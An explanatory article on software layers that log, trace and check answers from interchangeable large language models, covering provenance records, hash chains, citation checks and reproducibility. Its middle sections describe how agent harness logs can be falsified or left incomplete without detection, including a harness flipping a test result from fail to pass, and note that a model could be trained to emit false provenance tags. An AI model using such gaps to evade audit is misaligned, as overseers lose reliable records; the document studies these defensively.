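# Explanation layers on top of interchangeable large language models: what they can and cannot guarantee

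## What an explanation layer is and what it can see

An explanation layer is software outside a large language model that records, checks or explains the model's answers. The model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time computing which token is likely to come next. Most organisations rent their models, so their software sends text to a provider through a programming interface (API) and gets text back. The explanation layer works on that exchange. It may keep a copy of the text sent, compare the answer with the documents behind it, or show the reader which passages seem to have influenced the answer. Its designers want it to keep working when the organisation switches models, which limits what it can find out. This also distinguishes explanation layers from interpretability research, which studies the computation inside a particular model.

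### One request from question to screen

Suppose a purchasing manager asks the company's assistant when a supply contract ends. Before any model is involved, a search program picks out the passages in the company's files that look most relevant, a step called retrieval. Here it finds three. Source A gives the start date as 1 January 2025 and the term as three years. Source B adds one year to the term. Source C is an email that states the end date, 31 December 2028.

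The assistant's software joins these passages to the operator's standing instructions and the manager's question. It sends the combined text, called the context, to the model through the API. The model returns one sentence saying that the contract ends on 31 December 2028. The layer may then run checks, such as whether the cited passage contains that date, before the manager sees the answer with some links or highlighting.

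The date fits the documents, since three years from 1 January 2025 end on 31 December 2027 and the extra year in B extends that to the end of 2028. But the model could have either calculated the date from A and B or copied it from C, and the sentence on the manager's screen would be the same. The layer has access to everything its own software assembled and to the text that came back. Any information about how the model produced that text depends on what the provider chooses to return.

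### Why the model changes and the layer stays

Organisations want to replace models because the models keep changing. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists five new general-purpose models between 3 September and 26 October 2026, with GPT-6.1 Sol arriving one week after GPT-6 Sol. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. It also set shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for the chat versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Customers who use the name "chat-latest" can switch models without doing anything, because the name points to whatever OpenAI currently runs in ChatGPT. A company that built its audit trail on one model's special features would have to rebuild it several times a year.

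Switching providers takes little more effort. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a program written for OpenAI's models can call Claude, Anthropic's model, after its developer changes the web address, the access key and the model name. The program then runs, but without some features that an explanation layer might depend on. Anthropic ignores most unsupported settings without returning an error. It also moves all system messages (the operator's instructions) to the start of the conversation. If a layer logged an instruction that was sent halfway through, its log would show the instruction in a different place from where the model received it.

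The law also requires some organisations to explain their decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step satisfies that duty. The duty covers decisions about people under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, so a question about a contract's end date would not trigger it.

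### Four questions inside the word "explainable"

People call an answer explainable when they can address any one of four questions about it. The questions come apart quite easily.

*What did the model receive?* In the contract case, it received A, B, C, the instructions and the question. The layer's own software put these together, so the question can be answered from a log, subject to complications like the one above.

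*Do the sources support the claim?* A source supports a claim if a reader who accepts the source should accept the claim. C supports the claim by itself. A and B support it only together, because A alone points to the end of 2027 and B alone gives no date. Anyone with the texts can judge this without knowing whether a model wrote the claim, or which model did.

*What did the model rely on?* A model relied on a source if the source played a part in producing the answer. The model may have done the sum, copied the email, or used both. The texts alone are not enough to determine which, because that depends on what happened on the provider's computers. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model relied on. If the model copied C and then cited A and B, the citation would be unfaithful even though A and B support the answer.

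*Is the answer true?* Suppose nobody ever signed the extension in B, and the author of the email took the date from the unsigned draft. The answer is then false, because the contract still ends on 31 December 2027, even though the model received all three sources, the claim has support, and the model relied on the sources it cited. Vendors do warn about this. Adobe's *Review citations and source content* says that citations "do not guarantee that the response is complete or correct". The same sentence says citations identify the content "used to support" a response, which could mean content the model drew on or content that backs up the answer.

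Not everyone needs all four. A manager who wants the right date doesn't need to know about reliance and is better served by reading A and B and asking the legal department about signatures. Reliance matters to an engineer who has to know whether correcting the email will change tomorrow's answer, or to a compliance officer asking whether a document that should have been excluded affected the decision.

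### What providers let a layer see

A provider returns at least the text of the answer. Many current models also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, but the layer may receive little of it. Anthropic leaves Claude's reasoning out of responses sent through the compatibility interface, although its native API can return a summary. With text alone, a layer can log, quote and compare answers. It can also prompt the model to explain an answer, but the explanation is more text generated by the same model.

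Log-probabilities are the next thing a provider might add. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, often along with a few runners-up. They reveal more than one might expect, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, explain. Just before it picks a token, the model holds a long list of numbers *z*, its internal representation of the text so far. Each token *t* has a fixed list of its own, *u*ₜ, and

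log P(*t*) = *z* · *u*ₜ − C,

where C is a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to one. An outsider who sees only a handful of log-probabilities cannot work out C. But C is the same for every token, so it drops out of a difference:

log P(*t*) − log P(*s*) = *z* · (*u*ₜ − *u*ₛ).

Two numbers from the API therefore give an exact reading of the model's internal state along one direction. For the contract, a layer could ask the model whether it ends on 31 December 2028, yes or no, first with the email in the context and then without it. If the probability of "yes" falls from 98% to 90%, the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" falls from about 3.9 to 2.2, and the layer has measured an effect of the email with two requests. A layer that receives only text would have to repeat each version many times and count the answers. In 20 tries of each, it should expect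 about two "no" answers without the email and fewer than one with it, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. This method suits questions with a short list of possible answers. Chlenski and colleagues expect many more missing values in open-ended text, where the tokens of interest may not be among the few that the API returns.

Fewer of the leading models return log-probabilities than did a year or two ago. Chlenski and colleagues got them from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because, they said, neither provides them. That claim is slightly too broad for GPT-5. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer reports getting log-probabilities reliably from these models with reasoning turned off. A reply in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, says the request works on GPT-5.4 but causes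 problems on its smaller version.

The same condition applies to the newer generation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two return no log-probabilities. If the assistant answered the manager with reasoning on, and the layer then switches reasoning off to collect log-probabilities, it is measuring a different process from the one that produced the answer.

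Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models, then dropped them for the 3.x models within about a year. When Dong (2025) announced the feature on Google's cloud platform in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, he wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box", but a word's probability doesn't explain why the model chose it. A user later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests that had worked until that day had begun to fail with an error. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and the reply on Google's forum was that it was working as intended for all 3.x models. Anthropic's compatibility interface for Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns an empty field.

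As a fallback, a layer could in principle send the same question thousands of times, leaving out different passages each time, and compare the answers. This needs no special access, but it takes time and money, and rate limits apply. At GPT-6.1 Sol's list price of $2 per million input tokens, a context of 20,000 tokens costs 4 cents to send once and up to $4 to send a hundred times, before any discount for repeated text. Providers have also removed some of the ways to reduce random variation between tries. Experimenters usually turn down the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance goes into the choice of each token, but Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any value below 1, and OpenAI does not accept custom values for GPT-6 Astra. A changed answer may therefore be due to the missing passage or to chance, and only more repetitions will separate the two.

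With complete access, the layer has the model's weights, so it can read every internal state and compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if any part of the input changed slightly. Among the models that Chlenski and colleagues compared, only those with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Qwen, allow this. The evidence suggests that studying an open model is an unreliable way to explain a closed one, even if both give the same answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and recorded how each model's answer shifted. They then measured how much of one model's behaviour a straight-line fit from another could account for. Between open and closed models, the median was 67% for the answers and 40% for the effects of removing sentences.

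More access did not automatically produce a better explanation in that study either. Attention weights, which describe how strongly a model connects one token with another, agreed closely among the open models, with a median of 90%. But at the median they accounted for 0.5% or less of the effect of removing a sentence. A layer with only an API and enough budget to test deletions would have given more information about what changed the answer than one that read attention weights.

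### What counts as a guarantee

From here on, a guarantee means a property, the assumptions under which it holds, and the party one must trust for those assumptions. For example, "The context for this answer contained the email, word for word" is a property. It holds if the request passed through the layer, the provider did not alter the text on the way to the model, and nobody edited the log afterwards. The reader must trust the company that runs the layer for the first and third assumptions, and the provider for the second. The property can also be a rate, such as at most one displayed claim in twenty lacking support. The assumptions then usually include that future questions resemble the ones used for testing.

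A guarantee of this kind is hard to obtain for reliance. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu et al., 2025) divides methods for tracing a model's output into two groups. Some plant a detectable marker in the data or the model beforehand. Others infer the origin afterwards from the output and the model's behaviour, and the paper describes their conclusions as "inherently probabilistic". Planting a marker requires changes to data preparation or model training, so an organisation that rents its model and wants to be free to switch to another is mostly limited to inference.

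Vendors' wording does not always follow these distinctions. Seekr, which sells a platform for building AI agents (programs in which a model can search and use other tools), offers a typical package. Seekr's *Explainability* lists three functions. One scores the retrieved passages that influenced an answer, another traces a fine-tuned model's answer to examples from its additional training, and the third locates retrieved passages in their original files. One stated use is to "document how AI systems reach decisions". Seekr's *Understand a response* describes how the user clicks a button, waits 5 to 15 seconds and sees the answer divided into highlighted segments beside a list of sources, with the most influential first.

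The influence scores run from −1 to 1 and come from removing sources and observing what changes. Seekr's *Attribute a response to its sources* says a positive score means that the source "supported the response", in other words that removing it would have changed the output. The guide calls this support, but it is reliance. When no source scores highly, the same guide concludes that the model wrote from prior knowledge, whereas Seekr's *Context attribution* says only that this "may" be so and adds that the method does not guarantee causation in all cases. The cautious version is better because several sources can lead to the same answer. In the contract case, the model could still reach its answer from A and B if the email were removed, or from the email if A were removed, so removing one source at a time could show no effect for any of them.

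The scoring function also works on text from outside Seekr's own agents. Seekr's *Get context attribution* requires the context, the question and the answer, and the service then runs between 32 and 256 trials with parts of the context removed. The request has no field for the model that wrote the answer, so the function is easy to keep when the model changes. But a reliance score applies to one particular model, and a customer who pastes in an answer from elsewhere cannot tell from the request whether the trials involve the model that wrote it.

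Seekr's *Trace a response to source documents* makes the boldest claim, that the third function lets a customer prove an answer "came directly from the exact files you uploaded". When a file enters the database, the software splits it into chunks and stores each chunk's page, line range and place under the document's headings. An identifier links each retrieved chunk to the original file, which the customer can download. If these records are sound, they prove that the search returned a given passage during the run and that the passage came from a given place in a given file. They don't prove that the model used the passage, because the records would be the same if the model had ignored it.

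## Recording which data reached the model

If the layer writes them at the right moment and in enough detail, records like Seekr's can show whether the model received a passage, but not whether it used it. For the contract question, the layer needs to record an identifier for each of the three files, the version of each file, and the position of the passage inside it. It also needs a hash of each version and passage, which is a short string computed from the text. If a colleague corrects source B next month, the new file will have a different hash, so an auditor can tell that it isn't the text the model received. The layer also has to keep a copy of the old text, because the text can't be recovered from the hash.

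The most important entry in the log is the full context, exactly as the software sent it. If the log lists only the parts of the context, an auditor has to guess how the software joined them and whether it shortened a long passage. The layer also stores the model's name and settings, any tool calls with their arguments and results, the answer, and the time of each step. The provider reports the model's name, which may be false.

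In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a fuller record for agents, with eight fields for each action: the action the model proposed, the verdict of any automatic safety rule, the human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources with their hashes, the versions of the code, and the party that delegated the task. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning traces differ between providers and contracts may forbid logging them. This suits an explanation layer that has to keep working when the model is replaced. They also specify a single way of turning each record into bytes, because otherwise two programs could write the same fields in a different order and get different hashes.

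### The contract question in PROV

PROV, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), gives different systems a common way to write such records. *Prov-dm*, which describes its data model, defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, summarises an entity as "a physical, digital, or conceptual thing with fixed aspects". An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The documentation for prov, a Python library that implements the standard, gives people, organisations and software as examples of agents.

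In the contract case, the files, passages, context and answer are entities, the call to the model is an activity, and the company's assistant is an agent. Named relations join them:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Passage B | *wasDerivedFrom* | Contract amendment, version 2 |
| Context | *wasDerivedFrom* | Passages A, B and C, the instructions and the question |
| Model call | *used* | Context |
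| Answer | *wasGeneratedBy* | Model call |
| Model call | *wasAssociatedWith* | The company's assistant |

*LLMography* (2026) points out that plain PROV doesn't specify how to represent prompts, responses or corrections. Two vendors could therefore follow the standard and still produce incompatible records. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to fill part of that gap. It records the model as one of the call's inputs, described by its name, provider and settings, and attributes the response to the agent. This is convenient for an organisation that switches models, because a new model replaces one item in the graph and the rest keeps the same structure.

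In PROV, *used* means that the call took the context as input, which a log can show. It doesn't mean that the model relied on any particular passage. If a layer drew a *wasDerivedFrom* arrow from the answer to the email, it would add a claim that isn't in the log.

### Making later changes visible

A hash chain ties the records together, so that nobody can quietly change one of them. Each record gets a hash that depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

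*h*ᵢ = Hash(recordᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

If someone removes the email from yesterday's record to hide that the model received it, the record's hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in the next record. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the final event both times because no later record stored that event's hash. Adding a combined hash for every batch of 100 events exposed those changes too.

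A person who controls the whole log can instead alter a record and recompute every hash after it, which creates a second chain, or fork, as consistent as the first. In the tests, neither the chain nor the batches exposed any of these forks. All of them were detected once the recorder published a hash for each batch on a public blockchain, where the operator could no longer change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network.

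A trusted timestamping service or a public append-only log can hold the hashes instead of a blockchain, as long as someone other than the operator runs it. A log inside the operator's domain may reveal tampering, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that the reader still has to trust the operator. A digital signature shows that the holder of a key approved the record, so an operator who holds the key can also sign an altered version.

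### What an intact log can leave out

These records don't show whether the documents are true. If nobody signed the extension in source B, then B is a misleading draft, but its hash is still valid and the log still correctly records that the model received it.

It also does not make the log complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this with a short argument that also applies to the contract case. Suppose the company claims that the model never received the confidential board minutes, and consider two possible histories. In one, the claim is true. In the other, the software also sent the minutes in a request that it never logged. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first,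 so a rule that never errs must answer "undecidable". Refuting the claim is much easier, since it takes only one authentic record of a request containing the minutes.

This argument depends on the assumption that the party writing the log can leave things out. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when it does. They studied harnesses, the programs that run an agent by passing messages between the model and its tools, and that usually write the log too. They added a hash chain to a harness called aider and then made it falsify its own log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 falsified logs passed the hash chain check. They also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

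Logs also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one involving invalid arguments, affected 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, yet the resulting logs looked complete and orderly.

Reading the log more carefully doesn't help much. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, the best of three model readers flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals, while a panel of people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Comparing the log with a second one did help. The second log was kept outside the harness and recorded its traffic with the model and the commands it ran, neither of which could bypass the recording points. The researchers looked for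 items missing from the harness's log and for items that appeared only there. On 84 further runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented content raised no false alarm. For those runs, they also retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the second log byte for byte.

An explanation layer that relays every request to the provider is well placed to keep this second log. But the log is independent only if the people who run the agent can't edit it, and complete only if the agent can't reach a model any other way. Dai and colleagues prevented the agent from using other routes by blocking every other network connection.

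Even then, the traffic log contains whatever the harness sent, whether or not it is true. In one test, a harness changed a software test result from fail to pass before either the model or the log received it. Only the separate record of the test program's exit code revealed the change. In the contract case, a search program could likewise return an altered version of B. The layer could detect this only by comparing the passage with the original file, which is a good reason to hash the file where it is stored as well as the text that arrives.

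The EU AI Act will require some of this logging. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. According to Zhao, it begins to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them, so a company could have the required logs and still be unable to show that the board minutes never reached the model.

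### When one answer feeds the next

The record becomes harder to follow when an agent works in several steps. Suppose the assistant first summarises each file and then answers from the summaries. The request that produced the answer now contains only a sentence the model wrote about B, and none of B's text. If the summary dropped the word "draft", an auditor can find the mistake only by tracing the answer back to the summary and the summary back to the call that received B. The layer therefore has to give every intermediate output an identifier and record which later calls received it.

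Souza and colleagues built such a record for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics simulation tests possible control settings, and an agent picks one with the help of a language model. The agent's earlier decisions go into later prompts, so one bad choice can affect the rest of a print that may have thousands of layers. Their software wraps each model call and each tool, stores the inputs and outputs, and links them with the sensor data in a single graph. A researcher can then query the graph for where a wrong value entered and which later decisions it could have reached. The demonstration was preliminary, and the live link between sensors and simulation was still under development. Like the simpler log, the graph narrows down the routes an error could have taken but doesn't establish which one it took.

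Separate fields make long logs easier to search. In a staged incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one entry where a safety rule had assessed a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, while a lookup by field returned only the right one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so the gap would probably be smaller in a real investigation.

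Research on explaining agents has also moved towards logs and away from scores for individual words in the input. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) propose that an explanation should include three things: a readable account of what the agent did, the evidence behind it (tool arguments and results, retrieved passages, changes in the agent's working state), and a check on the account, such as a replay. To test what can be learned from logs, they had GPT-5 read the records of an agent attempting 50 airline customer-service tasks and mark various kinds of lapse. The agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones.

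These percentages deserve some caution. They correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but elsewhere the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes on the same benchmark. Losing track may also be a symptom of a run that was already going wrong, so the study doesn't show that the marked lapses caused the failures. It does give a reasonable case for keeping full logs, since a reader can trace a marked lapse to the step where it happened.

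### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An auditor with a complete log can send the same request again but may get a different answer. One reason is that the model chooses each token partly at random. On models that still accept the setting, a temperature of zero makes the model always choose the most likely token. Another common precaution is to fix the seed, the number that starts the random choices.

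Neither is enough. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports asking an open Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed.

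This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text. The answer to the manager's question could therefore depend on how busy the provider was at the time.

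The most common of the 80 texts appeared 78 times. Two runs drawn at random would therefore match at most about 8% of the time, so an auditor who required an exact match would reject an accurate log at least 92% of the time. Those texts were 1,000 tokens long, but a one-sentence answer about a contract would probably match much more often, because all the runs started with the same text.

Thinking Machines also removed the variation by rewriting the basic routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. An organisation that runs its own model can get exact replay with roughly this slowdown if it also keeps the weights, software and hardware unchanged. A customer who rents a model is limited to what the provider offers.

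Variation between runs seems milder on a commercial service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's API, differences were rare and clustered at a few token positions. It also notes that the same open model can perform differently across providers, which is consistent with differences in prompt templates, numerical precision and serving software. A log should therefore name the provider as well as the model. Rounding can also change the probabilities behind an answer without changing its words, which is why *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies token probabilities directly. A layer that compares log-probabilities before and after removing the email has to allow for this noise.

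Changes over time add to the problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists drift in hardware and software among the causes of varying output. The model may also change. If a name such as "chat-latest" is reassigned to newer models, a request logged in June may reach a different model when it is sent again in December. A dated version name reduces the risk, but the customer still can't inspect what runs under that name.

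The log does allow a looser kind of replay. The auditor can rebuild the request from the stored copies, confirm the hashes, send it several times and see whether the answers agree in substance. For an agent, the auditor should also feed in the recorded tool results, because a web page or database may have changed since. The rerun can't prove that the original run happened as recorded, even if the answer is identical, and a different answer doesn't prove that someone falsified the log.

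### Data the model learned in training

Models answer from what they learned in training as well as from the data in their context, and a log of requests doesn't record what they learned. If the assistant calculates that a three-year term starting on 1 January 2025 ends on 31 December 2027, its knowledge of how to count a contract term came from training, not from any of the three sources. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a model's parameters don't link back to the training data by default, and that researchers can investigate the connection only if they have access to both. A layer on top of a rented model has access to neither the parameters nor the training data.

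OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and searches the training corpus for passages that match parts of it word for word. This is possible because the institute publishes the training data. A match proves that those words were in the corpus, but not that the matching document influenced the answer. A stock phrase such as "shall remain in force" may appear in thousands of contracts, and removing the one that OLMoTrace displays would probably not change the answer. The model might also have copied the phrase from the context. And if it learned a fact from a differently worded document, a search for exact words will miss that document.

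Influence methods address that causal question more directly. In the formulation that Pang and colleagues use, they estimate how the probability of an answer would change if part of the training data changed. The classic version, influence functions, scores a training example *e* for an answer *y* roughly as

influence(*e*, *y*) ≈ ∇log P(*y*)ᵀ · *K*⁻¹ · ∇log P(*e*).

Here ∇log P(*y*) is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to make the answer more likely, and ∇log P(*e*) is the same for the training example. The matrix *K* accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place. A high score means that more training on *e* should make *y* more likely. Computing the score requires the weights and the candidate examples, and for a large model *K* is too big to handle exactly, so researchers approximate it. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues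 that such methods take a lot of computation and that their results become unstable when training runs through several stages with different data and objectives, as it now usually does. Retraining the model without the example would test its influence directly, but the computation required rarely makes this practical.

Mo and colleagues instead propose DebugLM, which builds the tracing into training. The developer gives each dataset a tag and trains on every example in two forms, one with just the question and answer and one that adds a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When the developer later adds the marker to a prompt, the model writes a tag after its answer. On held-out questions from five datasets, two models with 8 billion parameters gave the right tag about 96% of the time.

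It is less clear what the tag means. Mo and colleagues count it as correct if it names the dataset the test question came from, which is different from identifying the data that caused the answer. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, trained to recognise the datasets, scored slightly higher, at about 98%. The test therefore can't distinguish a tag based on where the model learned something from one based on recognising a familiar type of question.

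Mo and colleagues reply with a second experiment, in which the models could answer only with the letter of a multiple-choice option. Text-matching methods then failed almost completely on one dataset, while DebugLM kept working. But the model still had access to the whole question when it wrote the tag, whereas the matching methods had little more than a letter to match. DebugLM is therefore more useful than text matching for short answers, but the experiment doesn't establish what the tag indicates.

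DebugLM also has to be part of training from the start, so nobody can add it to a finished model. Similarly, Seekr's tracing of fine-tuned models doesn't reach the far larger body of text that the original developer used. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a model to write false tags. A customer who receives a tag from a rented model would have to trust the developer's account of how the model learned to produce it.

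## Checking claims against quoted text and database rows

The log for the contract question shows that the model received A, B and C, but not whether they support the date on the manager's screen. Software can check this using only the answer and the sources. The simplest check searches the stored files for a quotation. A more ambitious one tests whether a passage supports a claim. If the answer comes from a database, the layer can also list the rows that produced it.

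### Searching for the exact words

In Foojay's *No Quote, No Claim* (2026), the programmer Somil Garg describes a quotation check he built for a job portal. The portal asks Google's Gemini why a job suits a candidate. Gemini has to return each reason in a fixed format, with an exact quotation of 2 to 12 words from the candidate's profile and another from the job posting. A few lines of ordinary code then search for the quotations in the text Gemini received, and a claim without a valid quotation never reaches the user.

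The first mistake the check caught was Garg's own. While writing a test, he typed "Java (3 years)" from memory, but the profile entry was "Java (Intermediate, 3 years)". Garg points out that models make the same kind of mistake.

If a quotation passes, the layer can guarantee that those words occur in the stored text. This assumes that the stored text matches the original document and that the search code works. The reader has to trust the company that runs the layer on both points, but doesn't have to trust the model or its provider, so the check works with any model. A model that misquotes more often will have more of its claims dropped, but the search will still reject invented quotations.

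An overly strict matching rule would reject some accurate quotations, because software that extracts text from a PDF may break a line in the middle of a date or change the shape of an apostrophe. The layer can safely ignore differences in spacing and punctuation marks, but if it also ignored missing words, it would accept Garg's mistake. A very short quotation, such as "one year", may appear in a dozen clauses of a contract, so the layer should record which occurrence it found and show the text around it.

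Some providers build in a version of this. For example, Anthropic's Citations API returns references to exact character positions in the source documents (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026, *Cited but Not Verified*). A plain text search still works after a switch to a provider without this feature.

An exact quote can still mislead when it loses its context. Suppose source B says, "Subject to signature by both parties, the term increases by one year." The model could quote only the last six words, and the search would find them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of problem occurs in deep research systems, in which several agents search the web and write a long report with citations. Two of the systems studied copy passages word for word from web pages. GPT-5 mini, used to check each copied passage against the full page, judged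 that the page did not support 3.8% of 189 passages in Nvidia's AI-Q and 6.4% of 110 in MS-Agent. GPT-5 mini makes mistakes, so these are estimates, but they suggest that the problem is real and fairly uncommon.

More basically, the quotation may be irrelevant to the claim. If the assistant told the manager that the contract ends in 2027 and quoted "three years" from A, the search would still find those words. Garg warns on Foojay that the code doesn't check whether the explanation follows from the quoted words. A quotation also can't establish that something is absent. When a candidate seems to lack a skill, Gemini can quote only the job posting, so Garg prompts it to write that the skill is "not shown in your profile".

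### Judging whether a source supports a claim

To check support, the layer splits the answer into claims and finds passages that might back up each one. A second model then judges whether those passages support, or entail, the claim, a task known as natural language inference. Some developers train small models for this task, while others prompt a general-purpose language model. The second model needs only text, so the layer can check answers from any model, but the second model's error rate may change if the answers come from a new model that words its claims differently.

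*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called ALCE and two measures that researchers still use in audits. Let *s* be a sentence in the answer and *C* the set of passages it cites. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the judge finds that text *P* entails *s*, and 0 otherwise.

The *citation recall* of *s* is 1 if the sentence cites at least one passage and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, with all the cited passages joined together. Otherwise it is 0.

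*Citation precision* applies to each citation separately. A citation *c* scores 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations can support the sentence without it:

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

The recall of a whole answer is the average over its sentences, and the precision is the average over its citations. For the sentence "The contract ends on 31 December 2028", a perfect judge would produce these scores:

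| Cited sources | Recall | Precision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | Neither supports the date without the other |
| C | 1 | 1 | C states the date |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1/3 | C is enough, so A and B each become irrelevant |
| A | 0 | 0 | A alone points to the end of 2027 |
| C and a second email with the same date | 1 | 1 | Each email is enough alone |

The third row is a bit odd. A lawyer would probably rather see the contract and its amendment than an email, yet citing them alongside the email lowers precision from 1 to 1/3. Citing a second email does not lower it. Gao and colleagues deliberately allowed redundant citations, because human writers often add them for credibility, but their rule allows them only when each source is sufficient alone. They acknowledge that the rule overlooks partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives a related example: one citation supports a whole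 sentence and another supports half of it. The rule marks the second citation as redundant even though it is reasonable. A low precision score is therefore weak evidence that a citation is bad.

Gao and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with human labels on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. The human annotators could also answer "partially supports", an option the judge lacked. The contract question would be harder than most of that test because the judge has to add four years to a date. If it fails to do so, an answer citing A and B gets a recall of 0 even though they fully support it. Gao and colleagues note that their datasets don't cover mathematical reasoning or questions that need several steps.

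### How accurate the checkers are

Checkers have improved since 2023 but still make many mistakes. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison, which tested the paper's own system on 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. The claims come from 11 datasets, including news summaries, meeting transcripts and answers to expert questions. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

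GauntletScore reached 79.51%, compared with 79.45% for the best other system on the public leaderboard. This is a tie, since the uncertainty in GauntletScore's result spans about two points. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they froze it before the test and published its verdict on every claim, so others can at least verify the score.

The average combines two kinds of error, rejecting supported claims and accepting unsupported ones. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of the models it consults, used alone, accepted 89.1% and rejected only 66.6%. Results also varied with the type of text. GauntletScore caught 92.7% of unsupported claims in a set based on Wikipedia citations, but only 57.9% in summaries of news articles. On the expert questions, all the leading systems scored about 60%.

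Suppose a company's assistant produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 lack support. At GauntletScore's average rates, the layer would catch 77 of the 100 and miss 23. It would also reject 163 of the 900 supported claims. The check would reduce the share of displayed claims that lack support from 10% to about 3%, but about two out of three warnings would be false alarms, so readers might soon learn to ignore them.

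A layer can lower the error rate by accepting fewer claims. GauntletScore first consults two models. Both confidently found support for 5,911 claims, and they were right on 98.7% of them. Those claims made up only a fifth of the test, and about 78% of all the claims in the test were supported. Using such a result to bound the error rate for new questions requires further assumptions and a set of labelled examples.

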